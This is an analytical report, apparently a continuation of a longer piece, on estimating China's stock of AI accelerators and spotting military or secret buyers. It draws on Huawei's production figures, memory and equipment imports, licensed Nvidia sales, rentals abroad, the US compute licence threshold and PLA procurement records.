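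The other two estimates differ almost entirely because of which memory they include. Counting only chips that use Chinese HBM, they are close, at 300,000 and 240,000. Epoch AI then adds 430,000 910Cs that use stockpiled memory, 80,000 950DTs that use memory smuggled in 2026, and 750,000 units of the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and assumed no smuggling. The agreement on Chinese HBM is weak confirmation, because both estimates use CXMT wafer figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

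The disagreement over the 950PR matters most because the chip makes up half of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI infers that it uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory than HBM, because the chip moves data at half the speed of the 910C and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. However, Tom's Hardware says the card built around the chip has 112 GB of HBM, and Huawei calls its own memory designs HBM.

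The bottleneck formula supports Epoch AI's account. If 750,000 cards each carried 112 GB of true HBM, they would need 84 million GB. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei had about 45 million GB left in its stockpile, and CXMT was barely producing any HBM. Either the chip uses other memory or Huawei could not have made nearly that many. If Huawei switched memory, it got round a shortage much as Iran did with carbon fibre.

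Epoch AI notes that *The Wall Street Journal* also reported an expected 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is a weak check, because the 750,000 figure for the 950PR is itself a report of Huawei's plans. A total between 1 million and 1.5 million seems most likely, and the lower half of that range is more probable if CXMT's delays were as serious as the autumn reports suggest. Epoch AI's conversion puts 1.5 million chips at 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output for the year.

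Estimates for past years also differ. An earlier Epoch AI article cited a report that 200,000 Ascend 910B chips were made in 2024, while Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips that year, most of them 910Bs.

### What imported machines show

Customs offices record most chipmaking machines under HS code 8486.20 and their parts under 8486.90. Analysts combine these figures with equipment makers' accounts to estimate how many wafers a country's factories could process. For lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers, the calculation is:

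wafers per month = machines × exposures per machine per month ÷ exposures per wafer

The number of wafers a lithography machine can support depends on which chips the factory makes. In a hypothetical case, a machine that can make 120,000 exposures a month could support 3,000 wafers a month of an advanced chip that needs 40 exposures per wafer, or 6,000 of an older chip that needs 20. SMIC needs many exposures because export controls deny it the most advanced lithography machines.

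Large purchases of chipmaking equipment are good evidence that a company is building factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on this equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also report that Huawei bought some machines to copy them, so part of the spending added no capacity.

Machine imports reveal much less about the number of AI chips. ASML's NXT:1980 lithography machine, which the company can sell to some Chinese factories, can make phone processors as well as AI chips. CXMT could move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, although it would need extra tools for stacking. If SMIC raised its yield from 30 to 60 per cent, it would double its output of good dies without importing more machines.

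Stockpiling further weakens the link between imports and production. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US equipment controls about six months later, or never, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines. CXMT stockpiled equipment this way in 2024. A surge in imports may therefore reflect the rules buyers expected, and a later fall may only mean they are installing machines they already own.

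Finished chips also appear long after the machines are bought. Manufacturers first have to install and adjust the machines. After that, SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar technology at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

Sales of specialised tools can hint at a company's plans. China's share of sales at Besi, which makes machines for bonding dies together, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI links this increase to Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, but calls the increase a noisy signal. Huawei is starting with phone chips and does not expect to stack the logic dies in its Ascend AI chips until 2030, so the sales are almost no evidence of how many AI chips it makes now.

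Imports of spare parts and materials should track chip production more closely than imports of machines do, because factories use up parts and materials as they run, and uninstalled machines need none. This is why CXMT's sample-sized orders were useful evidence. But factories can also stockpile supplies, and Chinese toolmakers may import the same parts to build new machines.

### When the parts come from inside China

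Memory imports will be a weaker guide to Chinese chip production as CXMT expands, because counts of foreign memory stacks miss chips made with Chinese memory. Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT could process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028 (The Korea Times, *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, 2026). Wang and colleagues expect it to use 100,000 of them for HBM. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make about 1 million H100e a year from Chinese memory alone. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million.

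Equipment imports should remain informative for longer, because China has made less progress in replacing the most advanced machines. But a limit based on equipment can shift quickly. In December 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) put CXMT, then at HBM2, more than two generations behind the leading memory makers. Ten months later, CXMT had sent customers samples of HBM3E, although one of Reuters' sources said the samples performed more like HBM3.

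Company accounts can replace some of the missing trade evidence. CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026, and its filings indicate that ordinary memory brought in about 99 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion. Even if all the rest came from HBM, that would be only about $86 million, enough at $15 per gigabyte to buy memory for about 45,000 910Cs. The filings are therefore strong evidence that CXMT made little HBM for sale in 2025, unless it charged Huawei far less than the market price. Huawei is not listed and, according to Tom's Hardware, does not say who makes its HBM.

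Researchers can also take chips apart. One teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Teardowns of newer chips could show whether Huawei has switched to Chinese parts, and would settle the argument over the 950PR's memory, but they would not show how many chips exist. Prices give a rough sign of scarcity. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese makers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

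ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is based on demand rather than parts. It starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e and assumes that chips do useful work 20 per cent of the time. At 30 per cent, the total would be about 1.9 million. The method cannot separate Chinese chips from foreign ones, and it would miss a programme whose models are unknown to outsiders.

A state that made every part at home could also omit a factory's output from published accounts. Satellite images and electricity use could still reveal the factory and its approximate size, but analysts would again have to guess its yield and how much of its production was AI chips.

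## How large a programme a stock of chips could support

Once analysts have estimated how many AI chips a country holds, they can calculate the largest model it could train in a given time. This is an upper limit and does not show what the country is actually doing. For China, the limit is several times the largest training runs with published estimates. It must also include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is not recorded as an import.

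### From chips to training computation

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, so researchers measure a training run by its total number of operations:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) could therefore perform:

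100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

Forty per cent utilisation is reasonable for a well-run project. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. The model's size and the amount of training text imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so utilisation was about 33 per cent. ChinaTalk's figure of 20 per cent is lower because it covers all of China's chips, many of which are idle at any moment.

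Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is among the largest published figures. It put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. There appear to be no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the details of training private. Their training runs may have been much larger, so the table can't show how a stock of chips compares with the current frontier.

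| Training run | Operations | H100e needed to finish in 90 days | H100e needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 260 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 | 40,000 |

These figures assume 40 per cent utilisation. On the same assumption, the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, or four times the Grok 4 estimate.

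### Why most countries would fall short of the limit

No country could put all its chips into one project. Some are broken or in warehouses, many are running models for customers, and the rest belong to different owners. To illustrate with invented but not extreme shares, suppose a country holds a million H100e and 90 per cent of them are installed and working. If half of those are used for customers, 450,000 remain for training. If the largest owner has a fifth of the remainder, or 90,000, its biggest 90-day run would be about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations, less than a tenth of the limit for the whole national stock.

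A few broken chips can hold up a large training run, because thousands of chips work in step and one fault can stop them all until the operator restarts from a saved copy. Owners of smuggled chips probably lose more time to faults than other owners, since they can't easily ask the manufacturer for help or spare parts.

A government could recover some of the lost capacity by taking over chips that serve customers. But if it took a large share, customers would notice slower or missing services, which would make the project harder to keep secret.

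A developer could exceed the totals in the table by training for longer or by using less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here. The table also measures only computation, and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a run the size of GPT-4's could now produce a better model than GPT-4.

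### When scattered clusters can work together

Two clusters in different cities can train one model if each has enough chips to hold a full copy and the link between them is fast enough. Each cluster trains its copy on different text, and the two then exchange the resulting updates to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, each cluster sends the other about 2 terabytes per exchange. That takes 40 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second, and 27 minutes over one of 10 gigabits a second.

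If each step of training takes 30 seconds and the clusters exchange results after every step, even the faster link would leave the chips idle more than half the time. Researchers have developed methods in which each cluster trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With 500 steps between exchanges, the slower link would add only about 11 per cent to the training time. However, the copies become different between exchanges, so the model may need more training to reach the same quality.

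Some work needs much less communication between clusters. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and then training them on the best answers. Scattered clusters can produce those attempts separately and send back only the text.

Joining clusters is therefore more realistic for one owner with a few large sites than for a state trying to combine hundreds of small ones. The small sites may have different chips, and the slowest can delay the rest. Many owners and operators would also have to know about the project. An analyst who wants a cautious upper limit should add up the chips at the large sites one organisation controls, and count those at small sites only towards work that can be split between sites.

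### Approved chips and delivered chips

Besides smuggled and Chinese-made chips, China's stock includes chips that US companies have sold it legally. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 accelerators to Chinese companies. EconoTimes lists two ByteDance companies among the buyers, with 150,000 chips between them. AMD was to supply at least 300,000 of the total. Its MI325X has about 1.3 times the peak performance of an H100, so the approvals amount to roughly a million H100e. The sales approved in those six months exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

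The number of chips delivered was far smaller. Nvidia (2026) reports that shipments to China of Hopper products such as the H200 made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, in the quarter to 26 July. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the following quarter and then stopped shipping them. Those sales were only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for that quarter.

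Forkast (2026), citing Reuters, gives a price of about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, and $890 million would buy about 33,000. Nvidia therefore delivered at most about 122,000 chips under these licences by late October, or 14 per cent of the number approved for both companies. The number could be lower, because the $2.4 billion may include other Hopper products. AMD's deliveries would add to the total, but there seems to be no public figure for them.

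Nvidia attributes the shortfall mainly to the Chinese government, which restricted purchases of the H200. When the buyer's own government can also block the sale, a US licence is therefore weak evidence that the chips were delivered.

A report of a much larger stock is hard to reconcile with these accounts. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), citing Reuters, says that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. The chips might belong to sellers who had not yet completed a sale, or the number might be wrong. The article also says that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which fits Nvidia's figures much better. An analyst should leave the 600,000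 chips out of China's stock until someone explains the discrepancy.

It is therefore uncertain whether legal imports exceed smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates H20 sales at 220,000 H100e. Adding 122,000 for licensed Hopper chips brings the legal total to about 342,000, which is half Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling but above the low end of its range. Chips that China bought legally before October 2023 would raise the total.

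Licensed chips should at least be easier to count. Each shipment must be tested in the United States, and the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The rule also requires the Chinese recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. But a licence does not guarantee that the chips stay with the named buyer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries. Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

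### Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters

Nvidia's accounts provide another measure of sales to Chinese companies. In November 2025 the company began sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. According to IBTimes UK, the change raised China's figure for the year to January 2025 by $7.9 billion, from about $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. Almost a third of the revenue from companies based in China and Hong Kong had previously appeared under other countries.

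Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026) gives the new figures for three financial years, which end in late January.

| Year ending | Revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Revenue from customers headquartered in China can't be reliably converted into a number of chips in China. These customers spent $7.9 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, which would buy about 254,000 accelerators at $31,000 each. But Hopper shipments to China accounted for less than $890 million of that quarter's revenue, so at least $7.0 billion came from other products or from shipments elsewhere.

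Gaming cards and other products outside data centres can't plausibly explain the difference, because Chinese customers would have had to buy about 97 per cent of the $7.2 billion worth that Nvidia sold worldwide. A good part of the $7.9 billion was therefore probably data-centre equipment, either network hardware or accelerators for use outside China. Server makers based in China or Hong Kong, for example, may buy Nvidia chips for machines they sell abroad. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping destination may be in a different place from the buyer's headquarters.

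The headquarters figure can also miss Chinese users, because it covers only companies that buy directly from Nvidia. If a Taiwanese manufacturer builds servers for a Malaysian cloud company that rents them to Alibaba, Nvidia records the revenue under Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24 per cent could have been worth up to $10 billion, and Nvidia's accounts do not break it down by country.

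### Computing power rented abroad

To estimate the computing power available to Chinese companies, an analyst has to adjust the number of chips in China for rentals in both directions:

available computing power = chips in China − chips rented to foreign users + chips rented abroad

Lawful imports and rented machines may account for roughly 1.4 million of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's total, which is what remains after subtracting Chinese-made and smuggled chips. Analysts who compare countries have to avoid counting a rented chip twice, once for the country where it is located and once for the country of its user.

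To limit these rentals, Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). The rule limits the share of each company's revenue that comes from Chinese customers, but not the total computing power those customers can rent. If all its customers paid similar prices, a provider with 100,000 H100e could comply and still rent almost half of them to Chinese companies.

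Rented chips are more useful to a commercial developer than to a secret state project. The data centre's operator knows who pays the bill and can see how heavily the chips are used, and another government can order the operator to end the contract. An analyst should therefore include rentals when estimating the largest model that Chinese companies could train, but give them less weight when estimating the largest project that China could hide.

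### The threshold of 12 million

The US rule of November 2026 sets a licence threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for data centres abroad. The threshold applies to computing power provided to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. A data centre's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

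The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or four GB300 NVL72 racks would exceed the threshold. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice that amount every year without a licence. 758 H100s would use less than a megawatt, at roughly one kilowatt each, so a data centre could exceed the threshold and still be far too small for analysts to find reliably in satellite images.

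The rule is meant to make it harder for these companies to "train advanced SI models" (SI stands for super intelligence), according to its text as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre just below the threshold would need about 53 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's and about four months for one the size of DeepSeek V3's. The threshold would therefore keep any single small data centre from training a very large model but still allow useful training.

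A company might try to avoid the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten data centres. But the rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, even if they are linked only digitally. The ten sites would probably count as linked if they were working on one training run, but might not if they were unrelated and running separate tasks. BIS would need records from all ten to tell the difference.

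Most of the record-keeping duties fall on sellers, who must obtain data centres' records of their customer checks, including checks on ownership. If a data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data centre that later begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived lawfully.

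Sellers using the exemption for US-headquartered recipients in the five countries where the rule newly requires a licence also have to report their shipments every month. The reports list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, and each product's name, quantity, TPP and transaction date, according to another National Law Review article. BIS could use these reports to estimate computing power by owner and country more directly than from customs totals. But the listed contents don't include serial numbers, so the reports alone would not show whether a particular chip later moved.

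The rule does not apply to data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company's rentals there would not count towards the threshold. It also exempts computing power used only for certain commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops or video platforms. The exemption requires a filing with BIS, but an operator could later run different software on the same machines.

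### What a national limit rules out

An upper estimate of a country's computing power is most useful for rejecting very large claims. The upper end of ChinaTalk's range for China is 4.8 million H100e, including rented machines. Together, these could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If someone claimed that China had secretly completed a run of 10²⁹ operations in that time, an analyst could reject the claim with some confidence. It could be true only if China had several times as many chips as the high estimate, or used them far more efficiently than expected.

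The limit is almost no help with smaller projects. A training run the size of GPT-4's would need 6,400 H100e for 90 days, or about 0.2 per cent of ChinaTalk's central estimate of China's stock. Even if analysts could count that stock to within 1 per cent, the error could be as large as about 28,000 H100e, enough for four such runs at once. ChinaTalk's actual range is so wide that a project many times the size of Grok 4 could go unnoticed within it.

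A larger stock of chips doesn't make a secret project much more likely, since civilian demand could account for it. A count of chips can therefore put an upper limit on the estimated size of a secret project, but it can't show that one exists.

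## Telling military and secret users from commercial ones

Analysts looking for a hidden programme also investigate individual buyers. They check who owns a buyer, whether it works with the armed forces, what it wanted the chips for and whether it has anywhere to run them. Chinese universities and military units publish records of many of their purchases. These records are good evidence that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want American AI chips. They reveal much less about how many chips the PLA has, and almost nothing about programmes that China is trying to hide.

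### Civilian demand, buildings and power

Civilian demand in China is too large and changes too quickly for analysts to subtract it from the national total and treat the remainder as suspicious. MERICS, a German research institute, reports that Beijing cleared Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in January 2026 to order about 400,000 H200s. ByteDance also planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend* (2025). A 10 per cent error in an analyst's estimate of that spending would be 4 billion yuan, about ten times the largest contract in WireScreen's study of Chinese military purchases, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

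Subtraction works better for a single buyer whose needs are easy to estimate. An order for 1,000 accelerators would stand out if it came from a hospital, but not if it came from ByteDance. The analyst would still have to rule out that the hospital meant to resell or rent out the chips.

An analyst can also compare an order with the power supply at the buyer's site. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) describes a plan for a data centre in Urumqi with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers of Huawei chips. The article carries a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and research papers. At roughly one kilowatt each, the H200s alone would need about 8 megawatts, and the whole site would need well over 10. If the site had only a 2-megawatt supply, most of the chips would be elsewhere, or the developer would never have bought them. Ample power would be weaker evidence that the chips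 were there, since developers often build for future needs.

Most known purchases by military-linked buyers are far too small for this check. A server with eight accelerators needs about 8 kilowatts, which an ordinary university building can supply.

### The C4ADS contracts

Chinese public bodies must publish notices of certain purchases, and analysts can search these notices for chip names. C4ADS analysed contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 per chip, which is close to the ordinary price of an H100. The buyers were in six cities, including Beijing and Kunming, and many bought from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

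In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. This suggests the chips came through unofficial channels, but it does not suggest they were intended for military work.

Another contract supplied an AI platform for a hospital at Peking University's Health Science Centre. It included a fast Nvidia network switch, Dell storage and a Huawei server. C4ADS notes that the university has indirect ties to the defence industry. Under a third contract, Minzu University of China bought a facial-recognition server for "smart" classrooms. C4ADS is concerned here about surveillance of ethnic minorities, which is serious but distinct from military use.

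C4ADS concludes that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. This finding is hard to interpret because it combines government ties with defence ties, and almost any public university has ties to the government. The contracts show that Chinese institutions could easily buy restricted chips, but are weak evidence that the armed forces used the chips.

### Blacklisted universities in November 2026

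A purchase is stronger evidence of military or secret use when the buyer is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American technology to a listed organisation, and the department usually refuses to grant one. The list includes the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities known for defence research.

On 11 November Reuters reported on 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. According to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s for its management school in October. It paid 874,700 yuan for the two, or about $61,000 per chip. Licensed Chinese buyers were paying about $27,000 per chip, so the price is consistent with a purchase through unofficial dealers.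 CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* adds that the university's cybersecurity school had bought another two in September for 796,000 yuan.

The university rented more than nine-tenths of its chips, so an analyst who counted only purchases would have missed them. Five contracts from 2026 gave it access to more than 50 Nvidia accelerators owned by Chinese companies. Under each of two contracts, the cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan to use a server with eight H200s for seven months. That is roughly 11 yuan per chip-hour, close to the 10 yuan that a supplier quoted another Chinese university for H800s, so the university seems to have paid an ordinary commercial rate.

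*CNN：至少6所遭美列黑名單中國大學採購輝達晶片*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, describes a larger review that CNN published on 19 November. The review covered nearly 300 records from a commercial database, most of which showed purchases of restricted chips. Of the 90 buyers, nearly 80 per cent were universities and nearly 14 per cent were research institutes. At least six of the universities were on the Entity List. The quantities were fairly small and many of the chips were old. Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, reported buying a single A100 in September for about $7,000.

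CNN could not confirm that the sellers had delivered every chip. Kate Koren, a former US export-control official, said some chips might come from stock that was already in China before the controls began. That is plausible for A100s, which dealers sold widely there until 2022, but unlikely for H200s, which the United States has controlled since 2023. The H200s probably came from smugglers or from the small number of licensed sales.

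### What the PLA asks for

Universities are at least one step removed from the armed forces, so requests from the PLA itself are better evidence of military demand. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted AI for tasks including choosing targets, detecting ships and submarines, and making and detecting deepfakes. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than finished systems.

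The number of requests depends heavily on what counts as AI. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent" and flagged 1,617. Probasco and colleagues found over five times as many in a much shorter period because they used a broader definition and a different search. Analysts therefore shouldn't treat either total as a measure of how much AI the PLA uses.

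*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects, work that could help a military detect or hide aircraft. McFaul and Bresnick could not estimate from the documents how many chips the PLA actually uses, and many of the documents required domestic technology.

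The most detailed counts come from WireScreen, which studied more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These are counts of records, not chips, and some of the A100 records may date from before the October 2022 controls.

The largest contract was for a 474-node computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, at 396 million yuan (about $55 million). That is about $116,000 per node, less than half the price of a server with eight H100s. At $31,000 each, the whole sum would have bought fewer than 1,800 H100s, enough for a substantial research cluster but one far smaller than those used to train the most advanced models.

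The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the records document agreements to supply chips but not final delivery. The records alone therefore don't justify the claim that John Costello, who wrote the study, made to the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. But many of the chips probably did arrive, because Chinese buyers must verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. Several blacklisted institutions also say on their websites that they use older Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*.

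### Owners, suppliers and blacklists

A company can avoid the Entity List by trading under a new name, so analysts look for details that two supposedly separate companies share. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that Changkuai, a server company that Nvidia lists as a partner, has a website registration number belonging to Hygon, a blacklisted chip company. The same three names appear on patents filed by Changkuai and by two other blacklisted companies, Sugon and Nettrix. One shared name could be a coincidence, but three are strong evidence of a connection. Like the ownership links around Megaspeed, these shared details don't show that chips reached a military user.

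Visiting a company's address can also help. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban* relays a *New York Times* report about New Matrix, a company with US approval to assemble H200s into computers. Recent checks found no clear physical presence at its listed address, and its owners had ties to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024.

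WireScreen traced 374 suppliers behind the PLA's purchases. Some were large public companies, while others were one-employee shells that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. A few switched from trading food to selling AI chips in a single day. A new shell company is a reason to look more closely, but dealers who serve ordinary customers may also use shells to get round US export rules.

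Investigators sometimes treat a supplier's other customers as a warning sign. The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won contracts from blacklisted or military-linked buyers since 2022. The records did not show that every contract included Nvidia products, and Nvidia can lawfully sell some of its weaker products in China. One partner, Shandong Yiran, said its contracts with such buyers included no Nvidia products. This sign is weak on its own, because a reseller that supplies many universities will probably supply some with defence ties.

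### From defence ties to military use

How common defence ties are among Chinese universities depends on what counts as a tie. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of universities with defence links, which C4ADS cites for Peking University, covered nearly 100 civilian universities when it began in 2019. China then had more than 1,200 universities offering bachelor's degrees, so the tracker included fewer than one in twelve. In CNN's sample, the six blacklisted universities made up about 8 per cent of the university buyers. C4ADS found that most of the buyers in its sample had defence or government ties. Large research universities are especially likely to have defence contracts, and they are also the most likely to buy AI chips for ordinary research.

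Even a university with close defence ties does a great deal of civilian work. The Wire China reports that, across six of the Seven Sons universities, the share of employed graduates working for defence contractors in 2019 ranged from 13 per cent at Harbin Institute of Technology to 26 per cent at Northwestern Polytechnical. A Beihang University graduate told the publication that military contracts were only a small part of that university's work. This evidence does not show what share of a university's chips is used for military work, but it suggests that the university's name alone is a poor guide to how its chips are used.

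The department and the stated purpose are more informative.

| Buyer | Chips bought, rented or sought | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | 16 H200s, rented | Adapting and training AI models | The Straits Times |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | At least 24 A100s, rented | Simulating structures and fluid flow | The Straits Times |
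| PLA Air Force Medical University | 8 H200s, sought | Medical AI and biosurveillance | NDTV |
| PLA research laboratory | 16 H100s, sought | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA cyber unit in Beijing | 4 servers with A100s, sought | Running password-cracking software | The New York Times |

Only the last two purposes strongly suggest work on weapons, sensors or cyberattacks. The fluid flow simulations might concern missiles, airliners or pumps. The cybersecurity school says it has a national defence innovation team and that many of its graduates serve in military units, so military research there is plausible, but such a school also teaches students and protects civilian networks. The medical university belongs to the armed forces, so its use of the chips would be formally military even if it used them only to diagnose patients better.

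Buyers can also misstate what they are buying. Live in the Future describes an April 2026 study by Cheung and Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, a US policy group. They reviewed tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions and found universities asking for "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory. No Chinese chip then in production had that much, but Nvidia's H200 did. The mismatch is good evidence that the universities wanted Nvidia chips and preferred not to name them. But pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese products would give even a purely civilian laboratory a reason to disguise its order.

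Chips sold to a buyer with no defence ties may still have military uses, because the PLA also adopts models that civilian companies trained. McFaul and Bresnick found one request for a DeepSeek model to control a group of uncrewed vehicles and another for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" features.

### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose that 2 per cent of AI chip buyers belong to a military programme, and that a warning sign, such as a supplier with no real office, appears in 60 per cent of those buyers and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 buyers, 20 belong to the programme, and 12 of them show the sign. So do 98 of the other 980. Of the 110 buyers who show the sign, 12 therefore belong to the programme, or about 11 per cent. This is more than five times the rate among all buyers, but about eight in nine buyers who show the sign are not part of the programme.

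A second sign that is equally common and independent of the first would raise the probability to about 42 per cent. Two signs are independent if, within each group, buyers who show the first are no more likely than others to show the second. Many signs in this field are not independent. For example, all the Seven Sons universities are on the Entity List, so an analyst who has already counted a university's membership of the Seven Sons learns nothing more from finding it on the list. The table includes a second sign that partly overlaps with the first, appearing in 80 per cent of the programme buyers already flagged and 50 per cent of the other flagged buyers.

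| | Programme buyers left | Other buyers left | Chance that a remaining buyer belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one sign | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| After a second, independent sign | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| After a second, overlapping sign | 10 | 49 | 16% |

Requiring two independent signs would miss 13 of the 20 programme buyers. An analyst choosing sites to inspect might accept one sign, but a government deciding whether to accuse a company should want several.

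Very common signs are almost worthless as evidence. If 95 per cent of programme buyers had some tie to the government or the defence industry, but so did 60 per cent of other buyers, finding such a tie would raise the probability that a buyer belonged to a programme from 2 per cent to only about 3 per cent. A PLA request for hardware to run password-cracking software is much stronger evidence, because the buyer is certainly military and few units would need that software for anything except breaking into accounts or testing security.

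All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The starting figure of 2 per cent matters most. If only 0.2 per cent of buyers belonged to a programme, a buyer with the first sign would have just over a 1 per cent chance of belonging to one.

### Why published tenders miss the most secret buyers

The PLA published the military documents in these studies because it wanted companies to respond to them. Probasco and colleagues explain that it especially wanted to attract commercial suppliers that had not worked with it before. The documents exclude classified purchases, which presumably cover the most sensitive work. A secret programme could also avoid a tender by taking chips from a state-owned company or giving the work to an institute that already has them.

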